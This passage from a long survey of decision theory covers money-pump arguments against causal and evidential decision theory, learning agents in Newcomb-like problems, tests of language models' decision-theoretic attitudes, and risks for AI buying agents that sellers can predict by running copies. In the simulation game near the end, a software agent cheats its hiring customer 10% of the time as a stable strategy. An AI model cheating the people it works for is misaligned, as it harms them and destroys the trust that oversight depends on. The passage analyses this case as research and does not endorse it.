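Oesterheld and Conitzer add that CDT is a refinement of expected utility theory, and that some of the most influential arguments for expected utility are themselves Dutch books. Gustafsson, for instance, uses money pumps to defend three of the theory's standard axioms. Oesterheld and Conitzer think it would be odd to accept such arguments for expected utility but reject them when they count against CDT. They acknowledge that a causalist can escape this charge of inconsistency by accepting expected utility for other reasons. Frank Ramsey's approach, for example, shows that anyone whose preferences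 meet certain conditions can be described as maximising expected utility.

Hájek, in *Dutch Book Arguments*, doubts that the mere possibility of a cunning bookmaker gives anyone a practical reason to change her beliefs. Going to Venice makes it possible to die painfully in Venice, but that is hardly a reason to stay away. Most people rightly believe that no such bookmaker is nearby, and they could refuse his bets if one appeared. The box buyer, however, can't refuse the seller's offers without violating CDT, even though he foresees them and knows exactly what she is doing.

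A causalist might answer that CDT is not meant for such cases, so doing badly in them does not show that it is wrong. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that their cases resemble Newcomb's problem, which is supposed to show CDT's merits.

*Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated* (Solomon 2025) gives causalists another reply, which is aimed at Spencer and Wells's envelope case and extends to several other unstable choices. CDT recommends the risky option only to someone risk-neutral. A causalist can therefore become risk-averse and choose the safe option, or dismiss the wish to play safe on the grounds that risk aversion is irrational.

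Risk aversion would help the box buyer too. Suppose he treats a ½ chance of the better result as if it were a ¼ chance. At equilibrium, each box is then worth −$1 + ¼ × $3 = −$0.25 to him, so he declines. But he would buy again if the seller raised the prize above $4. To profit at that prize, she needs an accuracy above 75%, whereas any accuracy above 50% would be enough without his risk aversion. His risk aversion therefore protects him only from less accurate sellers. Dismissing the wish to play safe is less promising here, because even a risk-neutral EDT buyer declines, since she expects to lose money on average.

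### A problem that punishes any theory

Schwarz imagines hosting a dinner at which guests with a record of endorsing CDT choose from a five-star menu, while evidentialists choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The evidentialists eat badly, but this is no evidence against their theory. The host rewards people for what they believe regardless of what they choose, so one might exclude such cases as unfair and judge theories by how they do in the remaining cases.

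In *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses*, Skalse (2021) argues that no decision theory can do best in every situation. Take any decision theory X. An agent may take one of two boxes but not both. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box is empty if X permits taking it and holds $2,000 if X forbids taking it. The agent knows this rule.

| What X permits | Contents of the opaque box | Followers of X get | Best available |
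|---|---|---|---|
| Only the transparent box | $2,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Only the opaque box | $0 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Either box | $0 | $1,000 or $0 | $1,000 |

If decision theory X permits taking only one of the two boxes, followers of a rival theory that recommends the other box finish $1,000 richer. If X permits taking either box, someone who always takes the transparent box does at least as well as any follower of X and may do better.

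This problem is harder to call unfair than Schwarz's dinner. Whoever fills the boxes needs to know what X recommends but nothing about the person choosing, and everyone finds the same contents. A causalist therefore can't complain that followers of other theories had better options. Skalse considers the reply that two people face the same problem only if they have the same beliefs. On this view, followers of X and of its rival face different problems if they know which theory they follow, because their beliefs then differ. But if agents can predict their own choices, that standard, like Ahmed's complaint about Wells, would also prevent one-boxers from citing their greater wealth in Newcomb's problem.

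CDT and EDT both require an agent who knows what two boxes hold to take the one with more money. Suppose X is one of these theories. If X forbids the opaque box, a follower who has worked this out knows that it holds $2,000, so X should require her to take it. If X permits it, she knows that it is empty, so X should forbid it. Skalse assumes that a satisfactory theory always permits at least one option, but neither CDT nor EDT can do so consistently here unless its followers are unsure what it permits.

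Skalse's construction doesn't make anyone lose money. Suppose the agent can buy a box for $1 or decline, and the box holds $3 unless the decision theory X permits buying it. If X forbids buying, its followers miss out on a $2 profit but keep their dollar. Skalse's argument refutes the demand that a theory always earn the most, which is stronger than any condition about voluntary losses.

### Weatherson's coins and signals

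Weatherson attacks comparisons of earnings with a game in which nobody can lose. A fair coin lands, and a player called Chooser sees the result and announces "up" or "down". A Demon, who has not seen the coin, hears the announcement and guesses how the coin landed. Before the game, the Demon predicted almost perfectly what Chooser would announce after heads and after tails. Chooser's payoffs are:

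| Coin and announcement | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, "up" | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, "down" | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, "up" | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, "down" | 0 | 44 |

After heads, every theory recommends "up", which pays at least 40 when "down" pays nothing. After tails, the best announcement depends on what the Demon expected. If he expected "up" after both heads and tails, hearing "up" tells him nothing about the coin, so he guesses at random. He also guesses at random if he hears an unexpected "down". If he expected "down" after tails, he takes "up" as a sign of heads and "down" as a sign of tails. Chooser's average payoffs after tails are therefore:

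| Announcement after tails | Demon expected "up" | Demon expected "down" |
|---|---|---|
| "Up" | ½ × 40 + ½ × 28 = 34 | 40 |
| "Down" | ½ × 0 + ½ × 44 = 22 | 44 |

An EDT agent trusts the Demon's forecast, so she compares 34 for "up" with 44 for "down" and says "down". Gallow's causal theory recommends "up", in effect because that row has the higher total (34 + 40 against 22 + 44). Weatherson reports that, among other causalists, Arntzenius would side with EDT here, Spencer would permit either announcement, and Joyce's answer depends on what Chooser initially expects to do. A result against one version of CDT may therefore not apply to the others.

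The EDT agent gets 40 after heads and 44 after tails, or 42 on average. A follower of Gallow's theory always says "up", so the Demon always guesses at random. The follower's expected return is 220 after heads (½ × 40 + ½ × 400) and 34 after tails, or 127 on average. If higher average returns showed that a theory was right, this game would be strong evidence against EDT.

If the payoff of 400 is replaced with x, the EDT agent still averages 42, and the follower of Gallow's theory averages (108 + x)/4. The averages are equal when x is 60, and the EDT agent does better when x is lower. At x = 40, for example, the follower of Gallow's theory averages 37. But Chooser can receive x only after heads, when both theories recommend "up" for any positive x. The theories disagree only about the choice after tails, so the ranking depends on a payoff that is irrelevant to that choice under both theories.

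Saying "up" after tails keeps the Demon ignorant, which benefits Chooser only in games where the coin lands heads. This benefit raises the average return of Choosers who say "up" after tails. Average returns therefore measure which theory it would have been best to adopt before the game, whereas both theories evaluate a choice only by what can still happen. Weatherson concludes that evidentialists can't consistently use the argument from riches, but leaves open whether defenders of functional decision theory can. Ahmed objected to Wells that the agents had different evidence about their own later choices. That objection doesn't apply here, because after tails every Chooser has the same beliefs about what she would have done after heads.

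Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that philosophers often say one theory outperforms another without defining performance, and proposes measuring it by the average payoff in a population if everyone were made to follow the theory, perhaps through education. In Newcomb's problem, which theory does better by this measure depends on how far the theory people adopt affects the predictions. If the predictor responds to it, a population of one-boxers gets rich. If his forecasts stay as they were, two-boxers each collect $1,000 more. The result for the box seller's customers depends on the same thing. A population taught CDT loses 25 cents a sale if her forecasts remain 75% accurate, but gains 50 cents if the teaching reduces her to guessing which box to fill. Sjölander's measure makes the comparison precise, but it evaluates theories as things to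 teach, and Weatherson's game shows that the question of which theory to teach can differ from the question of what to choose.

Weatherson's criticism largely doesn't apply to arguments from a sure loss. These arguments rest on the difference between what an agent ends up with and what she could have kept in the same problem, so what followers of a rival theory earn doesn't matter. The Monday buyer's loss also depends only on payoffs that he considers when he decides to pay. However, anyone who objects to his payment is judging a choice by the plan it belongs to. A philosopher who evaluates choices only by what can still happen may reject that standard too, and say that paying on Monday was right given what would have happened on Tuesday.

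### Two professors at Newcomb University

Critics can make either theory look foolish without using a money pump. *Newcomb University* (Elga 2020) does this with a short play about a potential donor who visits two professors.

Professor Causey keeps putting a finger into wall outlets and getting a painful shock. Each outlet scans the brain of anyone who approaches and predicts whether they will touch it. If it predicts a touch, it shocks the person either way, but the shock is slightly worse if they don't touch it, in which case it is delivered from a distance. If it predicts no touch, it gives no shock, and it plays a pleasant melody if touched. Touching is better whichever prediction the outlet makes, so Causey touches every outlet. The building's first-year students walk past the outlets without being shocked, and nobody has ever heard the melody.

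Professor Evidentia then prepares to fire a stun gun at the visitor, for the visitor's own good. A week ago, a device on the ceiling predicted whether Evidentia would fire, and gave the visitor twenty shocks if it predicted that she wouldn't. Firing now can only add another shock, but it is strong evidence that the visitor didn't get the twenty. When the visitor tries to say what happened last week, Evidentia blocks her ears and shouts, because knowing would remove her reason to fire.

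Both situations have the same structure as Newcomb's problem:

| | Newcomb's problem | Outlets | Stun gun |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT recommends | Take both boxes | Touch | Hold fire |
| EDT recommends | Take one box | Walk past | Fire |

The visitor calls both professors irrational. They answer that she must then find a decision rule that condemns both, but that anyone who tells Causey to walk past should also tell Evidentia to fire. In a note to the play, Elga agrees with the professors about the structure of the cases but suspects that the details mislead our intuitions in at least one. Readers may not fully believe that the outlets are special or that the device is more than a smoke detector. If the professors themselves doubted this enough, both theories would imply that they should stop. Elga concludes that defenders of either theory must also explain why the opposite answer is so tempting.

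Such an explanation is harder to find for the box buyer. Causey can't avoid a loss once an outlet has predicted a touch, since walking past would bring a worse shock, but the buyer can always keep his dollar. Doubts about the set-up don't explain why buying seems foolish either, because as soon as the buyer has paid, he himself agrees that his box is probably empty.

### What a loss over time can prove

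Philosophers disagree about what a sure loss proves when it depends on choices made at different times, as the Monday buyer's does. An example without a predictor shows why. According to a principle called Reflection, a person's present credences should match the ones she expects to have later. A student thinks there is a 1 in 5 chance that she will wake up gloomy tomorrow and give herself only a 1 in 2 chance of passing an exam. She thinks her chance would still be 3 in 4, because her mood has no bearing on the exam.

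Today a bookmaker sells her two bets that she considers fair. One costs 1 and returns 5 if she wakes up gloomy tomorrow. The other costs 15 and returns 20 if she passes, but he refunds the price if she isn't gloomy. If she is gloomy tomorrow, he buys the second bet back for 10, a price she will then consider fair.

| | Not gloomy | Gloomy |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on being gloomy | −1 | 4 |
| Bet on passing | 0 | −5 |
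| Total | −1 | −1 |

*Safeguards of a Disunified Mind* (Rabinowicz 2014) takes these bets from David Christensen. Knowing about them in advance doesn't protect the student. Rabinowicz uses Brian Skyrms's reply, in which a persistent bookmaker will make tomorrow's offer whatever she does today. If he also adds a tiny bonus to each bet, she does better by accepting today's bets, because refusing them would not prevent tomorrow's.

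The student is surely right to distrust her gloomy self, so a guaranteed loss over time doesn't always show that the attitudes behind the first trade were mistaken. In *Diachronic Rationality*, Maher calls the Dutch book argument for Reflection fallacious, but holds that under suitable conditions it is irrational to actually let one's credences shift in a way that violates the principle. The fault would then lie with the gloomy self. The box buyer can't blame his loss on such a lapse, because he expects to apply CDT correctly on Tuesday.

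Hájek reports Maher's distinction between accepting a sure loss, which can be rational, and choosing a dominated act, which can't. For example, Hájek notes that it is better to lose a penny for certain than to accept a 0.999 chance of losing a million dollars. By Maher's standard, the buyer does nothing irrational on Monday. If he refuses to opt out, he may lose $1 on Tuesday, so refusing is not better in every state than paying. Only the plan of refusing both offers is, and whether this matters depends on whether a decision theory should be judged by whole plans.

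Christensen thinks exploitability needn't show that a decision theory is wrong. As Hájek describes it, Christensen's comparison is with a husband and wife whose different opinions let a bookmaker exploit them jointly, although neither is irrational. The analogy fits the student better than the box buyer, since Oesterheld and Conitzer's married couple have no differences of opinion and still lose 20 cents. Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, rejects arguments from exploitability altogether. Hedden holds that theories of rationality evaluate decisions, and denies that we can infer which beliefs and preferences are rational from how rational agents behave over time.

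Rabinowicz accepts these arguments in a weaker form. He argues that a bookmaker can exploit a competent agent who prefers more money only if she is "disunified", meaning that she decides on each offer separately. Someone who decided on all the offers together would never choose a package that was certain to lose money. A Dutch book therefore supports only the conditional advice to satisfy the principle if one decides on offers separately. In *Pragmatic Arguments for Rationality Constraints*, he adds that such arguments don't establish that the principle is rational in itself. He also considers the diachronic arguments more compelling than those in which all the bets come at once, because it is harder to settle future decisions in advance than to consider several present offers together. Isaac Levi took the opposite view, that the diachronic arguments are invalid.

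On Rabinowicz's view, the Monday opt-out shows that CDT costs money for someone who cannot settle Tuesday's decision in advance. But the original Adversarial Offer involves only one decision, so the buyer has no separate decisions to unify, and he still loses money on average. If the seller predicts perfectly, the buyer is certain to lose his dollar. Rabinowicz's claim about disunified agents therefore seems to need an exception for predictors who set the payoffs according to the choice they expect. For the same reason, a defender of CDT can use doubts about diachronic arguments to excuse the Monday payment, but not the purchase that the payment prevents.

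Even a successful Dutch book against CDT would not be an argument for EDT. Hájek points out that if everyone who breaks a rule can lose money, this is a reason to obey the rule only if those who obey it are safe from such losses, or at least might be. Conitzer's bets show that EDT agents are not safe in general. Proofs of safety also come with conditions, since an agent who obeys one rule can still lose money by breaking another. Safety is also not enough to make a theory correct, because an agent who refused every offer would never lose money to a bookmaker but would also turn down free money.

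## AI agents that trade with parties able to predict them

The box seller only has to predict her customer slightly better than chance, but she may not have enough information to do that for a stranger who chooses only once. A software agent that buys things on someone's behalf gives her more information. She may have its code, run a copy of it, or study the choices that other copies have already made.

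Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that anyone who has the source code of a deterministic program can predict it perfectly, however the program works. A causalist who insists that real CDT agents are unpredictable would therefore have to say that no deterministic program can follow CDT. In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) compare AI systems with employees whose employers try to predict their trustworthiness. They expect predictions of AI to be more accurate because the predictor may have the source code.

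Someone with a copy of an agent can also test what it would do in circumstances it never meets. *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an environment that runs the agent's code on an altered history in which every past reward was zero. The agent gains 1 if its real action matches the simulated one and loses 1 if it doesn't. A seller could use the same technique to learn, before making any offers, which ones an agent would accept.

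### How well a copy predicts an agent that samples

Language models usually pick each word at random from a probability distribution, so two runs on the same prompt can end differently. Suppose a buyer's reasoning leads it to B1 on 70% of runs and to B2 on the other 30%. The buyer could still be following CDT on every run if its credences about the boxes vary between runs.

If the buyer chooses between two options with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, a single copy with its own random draws makes the same choice with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. The seller can do better by running many copies and forecasting the most common choice, which is right 70% of the time. If she has the buyer's seed, the number that determines a program's pseudo-random draws, one copy is right every time.

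With a $3 prize in the box she expects the buyer to leave, and no seed, the results are:

| Chance of the likelier box | Accuracy of one copy | Accuracy of a majority forecast | Buyer's average result against the majority forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | gains $0.50 |
| 60% | 52% | 60% | gains $0.20 |
| 70% | 58% | 70% | loses $0.10 |
| 90% | 82% | 90% | loses $0.70 |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | loses $1 |

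With a smaller prize, the seller can profit from a weaker bias toward one box. At $2.10, the buyer in the second row loses 16 cents on average, and it avoids an average loss only if it picks the likelier box at most 52.4% of the time. If the true split is 55 to 45, the seller needs only about 270 runs for a 95% chance of identifying the likelier box. However, her copies need the buyer's prompt as well as its code, and private instructions from the user could change the split.

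Private randomness therefore protects a buyer only if the probabilities are close to even and the seller can't find out the draw. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) think it realistic that others will know an AI system's probabilities but not its draws. They add that anyone who can run the code can estimate the probabilities by sampling, even if nobody can read them from the code.

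### What a learning agent settles on

Developers usually train an agent rather than program a decision theory into it, so its behaviour depends on how it learned and what it was rewarded for. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, considers an agent that maximises a score from an overseer. The agent's behaviour depends on both the decision theory it uses to choose actions and the one the overseer uses to evaluate them.

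Bell and colleagues study agents that learn from their own rewards in environments that respond to their policy, by which they mean the probabilities with which the agent takes each action. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the opaque box holds 10 or nothing and the other box holds 5. If the agent takes one box with probability p, the predictor fills the opaque box with probability p. On average:

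One box: 10p

Two boxes: 10p + 5

The best policy is to one-box every time, which earns 10. But an agent that keeps a running estimate of what each action pays will find that two-boxing pays 5 more at every value of p. It shifts towards two-boxing, and its income falls to 5.

This is an instance of a general theorem proved by Bell and colleagues. If an agent learns accurate values for its actions, and in the long run nearly always takes the action it values most, then any policy it converges to is ratifiable. An agent that kept taking a worse action would eventually notice and change its policy.

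The same learning rule can produce behavior that resembles CDT or EDT, depending on whether the predictor foresees the agent's experiments. An agent that occasionally two-boxes at random when the predictor expected one-boxing discovers that two-boxing earns more. If the predictor foresaw these trials too, they would usually turn up an empty box, and the agent would learn to take one box. Simple learners in *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) settled on the action with the highest expected utility in a version of Newcomb's problem.

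The only ratifiable policy against the box seller is to buy each box half the time. An agent that nearly always takes its favourite option can't follow that policy, so its own policy never settles, but it need not lose much. Suppose it values each box at the average of what that box has earned it so far, and the seller can predict its favourite option but not its random trials. It buys an empty B1, then an empty B2, and then declines. When a random trial turns up a full box, it gains $2 and keeps buying that box until one or two empty ones cancel the gain. Its total loss never exceeds about $2, however many offers it receives. A CDT buyer may remember the same losses but does not treat them as a reason to decline.

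Bell and colleagues also simulated a variant of Death in Damascus in which death in Aleppo is milder. The best policy is to go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time, and this is also the only ratifiable policy. Agents reliably found it if their choices became less random slowly enough. In a rock-paper-scissors game where a win scores 1 and a loss scores -10, agents faced an opponent who chose moves with the same probabilities as they did. The agents kept switching moves, but stayed with each one for longer and longer. Bell and colleagues conjecture that such agents never settle in this game. During those long stretches, an opponent who watched their recent play could easily predict them.

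### A learner that money pumps cannot drain forever

In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) propose a standard of rationality for agents with limited computing power. The agent faces an endless series of choices and states the reward it expects from each. It has a set of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. In the long run, the agent must not, on average, expect more than it gets. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent expects, the agent must keep testing it, and may keep rejecting it only if the total amount by which rewards fall short of its promises grows without limit.

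The test case is a simplified Adversarial Offer with two options. One pays ½ for certain. The other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the certain option, and 0 otherwise. An agent that always knew its own choice in advance would contradict itself, because it would prefer whichever option it was not going to take.

The learner avoids this. One hypothesis recommends the certain option and predicts, always correctly, that it will pay ½. The learner can therefore reject this hypothesis only finitely many times, after which it must expect at least ½. Since it may not overestimate, it must also earn ½ on average. The other option pays 0 whenever the learner takes it, so the learner eventually chooses the certain option almost always.

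The general theorem covers any series of choices in which some option guarantees a known amount and the agent can identify that option efficiently. In the long run, the agent earns at least that amount on average. Oesterheld and colleagues describe this as immunity to money extraction. The guaranteed amount is $0 both for the box seller's customer and in the Monday opt-out, since refusing on Monday and declining on Tuesday cost nothing. These agents also learn to take one box in Newcomb's problem, and the standard does not require them to randomise.

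The theorem is the best available answer to a seller who returns to the same customer every day. It is much less useful to an agent that makes one expensive purchase, because it doesn't limit early losses. It concerns only the average loss, so the total could keep growing, as long as it grew ever more slowly.

Everitt and colleagues show that EDT does not specify a single formula for agents that plan with a model of the world. They find one natural way to extend CDT to a sequence of actions and observations, but two ways to extend EDT. An action-evidential agent treats only its next action as evidence about what it will observe next. A policy-evidential agent also treats its planned later actions as evidence.

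The difference affects Wells's coin-and-light case. Suppose the agent's model gives it an even chance of buying the box, and so gives the light an even chance of being on. The action-evidential agent values looking and then buying at ½ × $3,000 − ½ × $3,667, or about −$333, and values paying the $2,000 fee at −$1,000, so it looks. The policy-evidential agent counts its plan to buy as evidence that the light will probably be off, values looking at −$2,000, and pays the fee. The first agent avoids a needless payment but then buys the box, and loses $2,000 on average, while the second loses $1,000.

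### What language models say about these problems

Language models are trained on writing about decision theory, so researchers can ask them questions about it. The main dataset is DTBench, which Oesterheld and others introduced in 2024. According to Epoch AI, it has 407 questions with correct answers, on which guessing scores 40%, and 130 questions about attitudes, such as whether to take one box in Newcomb's problem. In 2024, models that reasoned better about decision theory were also more likely to take one box.

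Competence is no longer the limit for AI agents. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 correctly answers 98% of the questions that have correct answers. Developers have also started to run such tests themselves, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model has a section on decision theory.

Attitudes are harder to measure. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* reports an informal test of seven models from early 2026, including Claude Opus 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3. All seven took one box in Newcomb's problem. When the possible prize in the opaque box fell from $1 million to $1,001, only DeepSeek and Kimi switched to taking both boxes.

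EDT recommends taking two boxes here unless the predictor is more than 99.95% accurate. With a 99% accurate predictor, it values one box at 0.99 × $1,001 ≈ $991 and two boxes at 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $2,001 ≈ $1,010. DeepSeek and Grok both made this calculation, and Grok still took one box. A model that takes one box here is following neither EDT nor CDT, unless it assumes a nearly perfect predictor. The other models' choices therefore don't show that they were more firmly evidentialist.

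Some of DTBench's attitude questions are also poor evidence. *Opus 4.7 Part 1* quotes one that asks whether an AI assistant must warn the programmer after noticing that a program will train an agent to act more like a causalist. Claude Opus 4.7 answered "no" all four times, which counts as a CDT answer, although an evidentialist could easily agree.

Training can change these attitudes. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* describes a 2026 experiment on Moonshot's model Kimi K2.6. In one prompt, two market stalls run by copies of the model each decide whether to hold their price or slash it. If both hold, each earns 1, and if both slash, each earns 0. If only one slashes, it earns 2 and the other loses 1.

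The experimenters sampled 16 answers to each prompt, scored each answer by its average result against the others, and reinforced those that beat the group's average. Let c be the share of a large group that holds. Then:

Hold: c − (1 − c) = 2c − 1

Slash: 2c

Group average: c

Slashing always scores one point more than holding, so training favours it, even though the group's average score falls from 1 to 0 as slashing becomes more common. One sampled answer can depart from the policy without changing what the others do, as in Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem.

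Besides changing Kimi's pricing, the training made it 3.4 times as likely to call CDT the correct decision theory. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 of its answers changed from EDT to CDT and two changed the other way. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which had no such training, each preferred functional decision theory in all 100 samples. The experimenters stress that they designed the training to produce the effect with limited resources, and that commercial training with several agents may push models towards CDT much more weakly.

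None of these tests records what a model buys. The theory a model states may be a poor guide to that. In one run at the start of training, Kimi called slashing the dominant strategy but then reasoned its way to holding. A buyer like this could choose differently from run to run, and the seller would learn from its copies of the model how often it makes each choice.

### When it pays to be simulated

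Being predictable can also help an agent. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can pay to simulate the other. Suppose a customer can hire a software agent or walk away. If she hires it and it works honestly, each gains 1. If it cheats, it gains 2 and she loses 1. If she can't simulate the agent, she expects it to cheat, so she walks away and both get nothing.

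Now let her pay 0.1 to run a copy and learn what the agent will do before she decides. The game then has a stable outcome in which the agent cheats 10% of the time and she runs the copy half the time:

| Choice | Average result |
|---|---|
| Customer hires without checking | 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.8 |
| Customer runs the copy first | 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 = 0.8 |
| Agent works honestly | 1 |
| Agent cheats | ½ × 2 + ½ × 0 = 1 |

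Neither side can gain by changing its behaviour, and both do better than without simulation. Kovařík and colleagues prove that it is computationally hard, in general, to decide whether simulation adds a stable outcome that is better for both players.

The arrangement would fail if the agent could randomize privately. The customer could then learn only the agent's probabilities from the copy, so the agent could cheat just under half the time and still be barely worth hiring. She would gain less than she paid for the copy, so she would go back to walking away. Private randomness therefore makes an agent harder to trust, even though it protects a buyer from the box seller.

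Two learners that meet Oesterheld and colleagues' standard can learn to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma even though each considers only its immediate reward. Under their theorem, such learners can also settle close to any other pattern of play that gives each of them more than it could guarantee itself.

### Buying on a user's behalf

None of these studies records an AI agent losing money to a seller who ran a copy of it. The nearest thing to a real case involves self-driving cars. Bell and colleagues cite reports that human drivers bully cautious ones, and suggest that drivers who know these cars rarely take risks may cut them off more often. Experiments have shown that simple learners can fail to settle on a policy and that training can move a language model towards CDT. The box sale, the Monday opt-out and the termite letter remain thought experiments for AI agents. *Every major LLM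 is a 1-box smoking thirder* quotes a funding appeal warning that CDT makes AI systems "susceptible to acausal money pumps", but this too remains hypothetical.

How easily a seller can predict an AI agent depends partly on who can copy the agent. If its weights are public, or many customers use the same model with similar prompts, a seller can easily sample its choices. Before anyone predicts its choice, an agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) should then adopt a rule to decline the seller's boxes, because CDT won't recommend declining once the seller has filled them.

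An agent that sees the same kind of offer many times can compare what it has gained by accepting with what it would have kept by declining, and stop accepting when doing so loses money. Its user would still want a spending limit, because the agent may lose a lot before it stops. For a single large purchase, there is no record to learn from, so only a rule fixed in advance helps.

An agent that follows EDT will decline the boxes without such a rule. But it needs a rule against paying in cases like the termite letter, and it should adopt that rule before any letter arrives.

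If the agent relies on randomness, it should draw from a source the seller can't read and keep the odds nearly even. If it also needs customers to trust it, it should let them check the draws it makes when dealing with them, or accept some other binding limit on what it can do.

Developers could test a model for the weakness by offering it the two boxes a few hundred times to find its most common choice. They could then fill the boxes according to that choice and count the model's money over a new set of runs.
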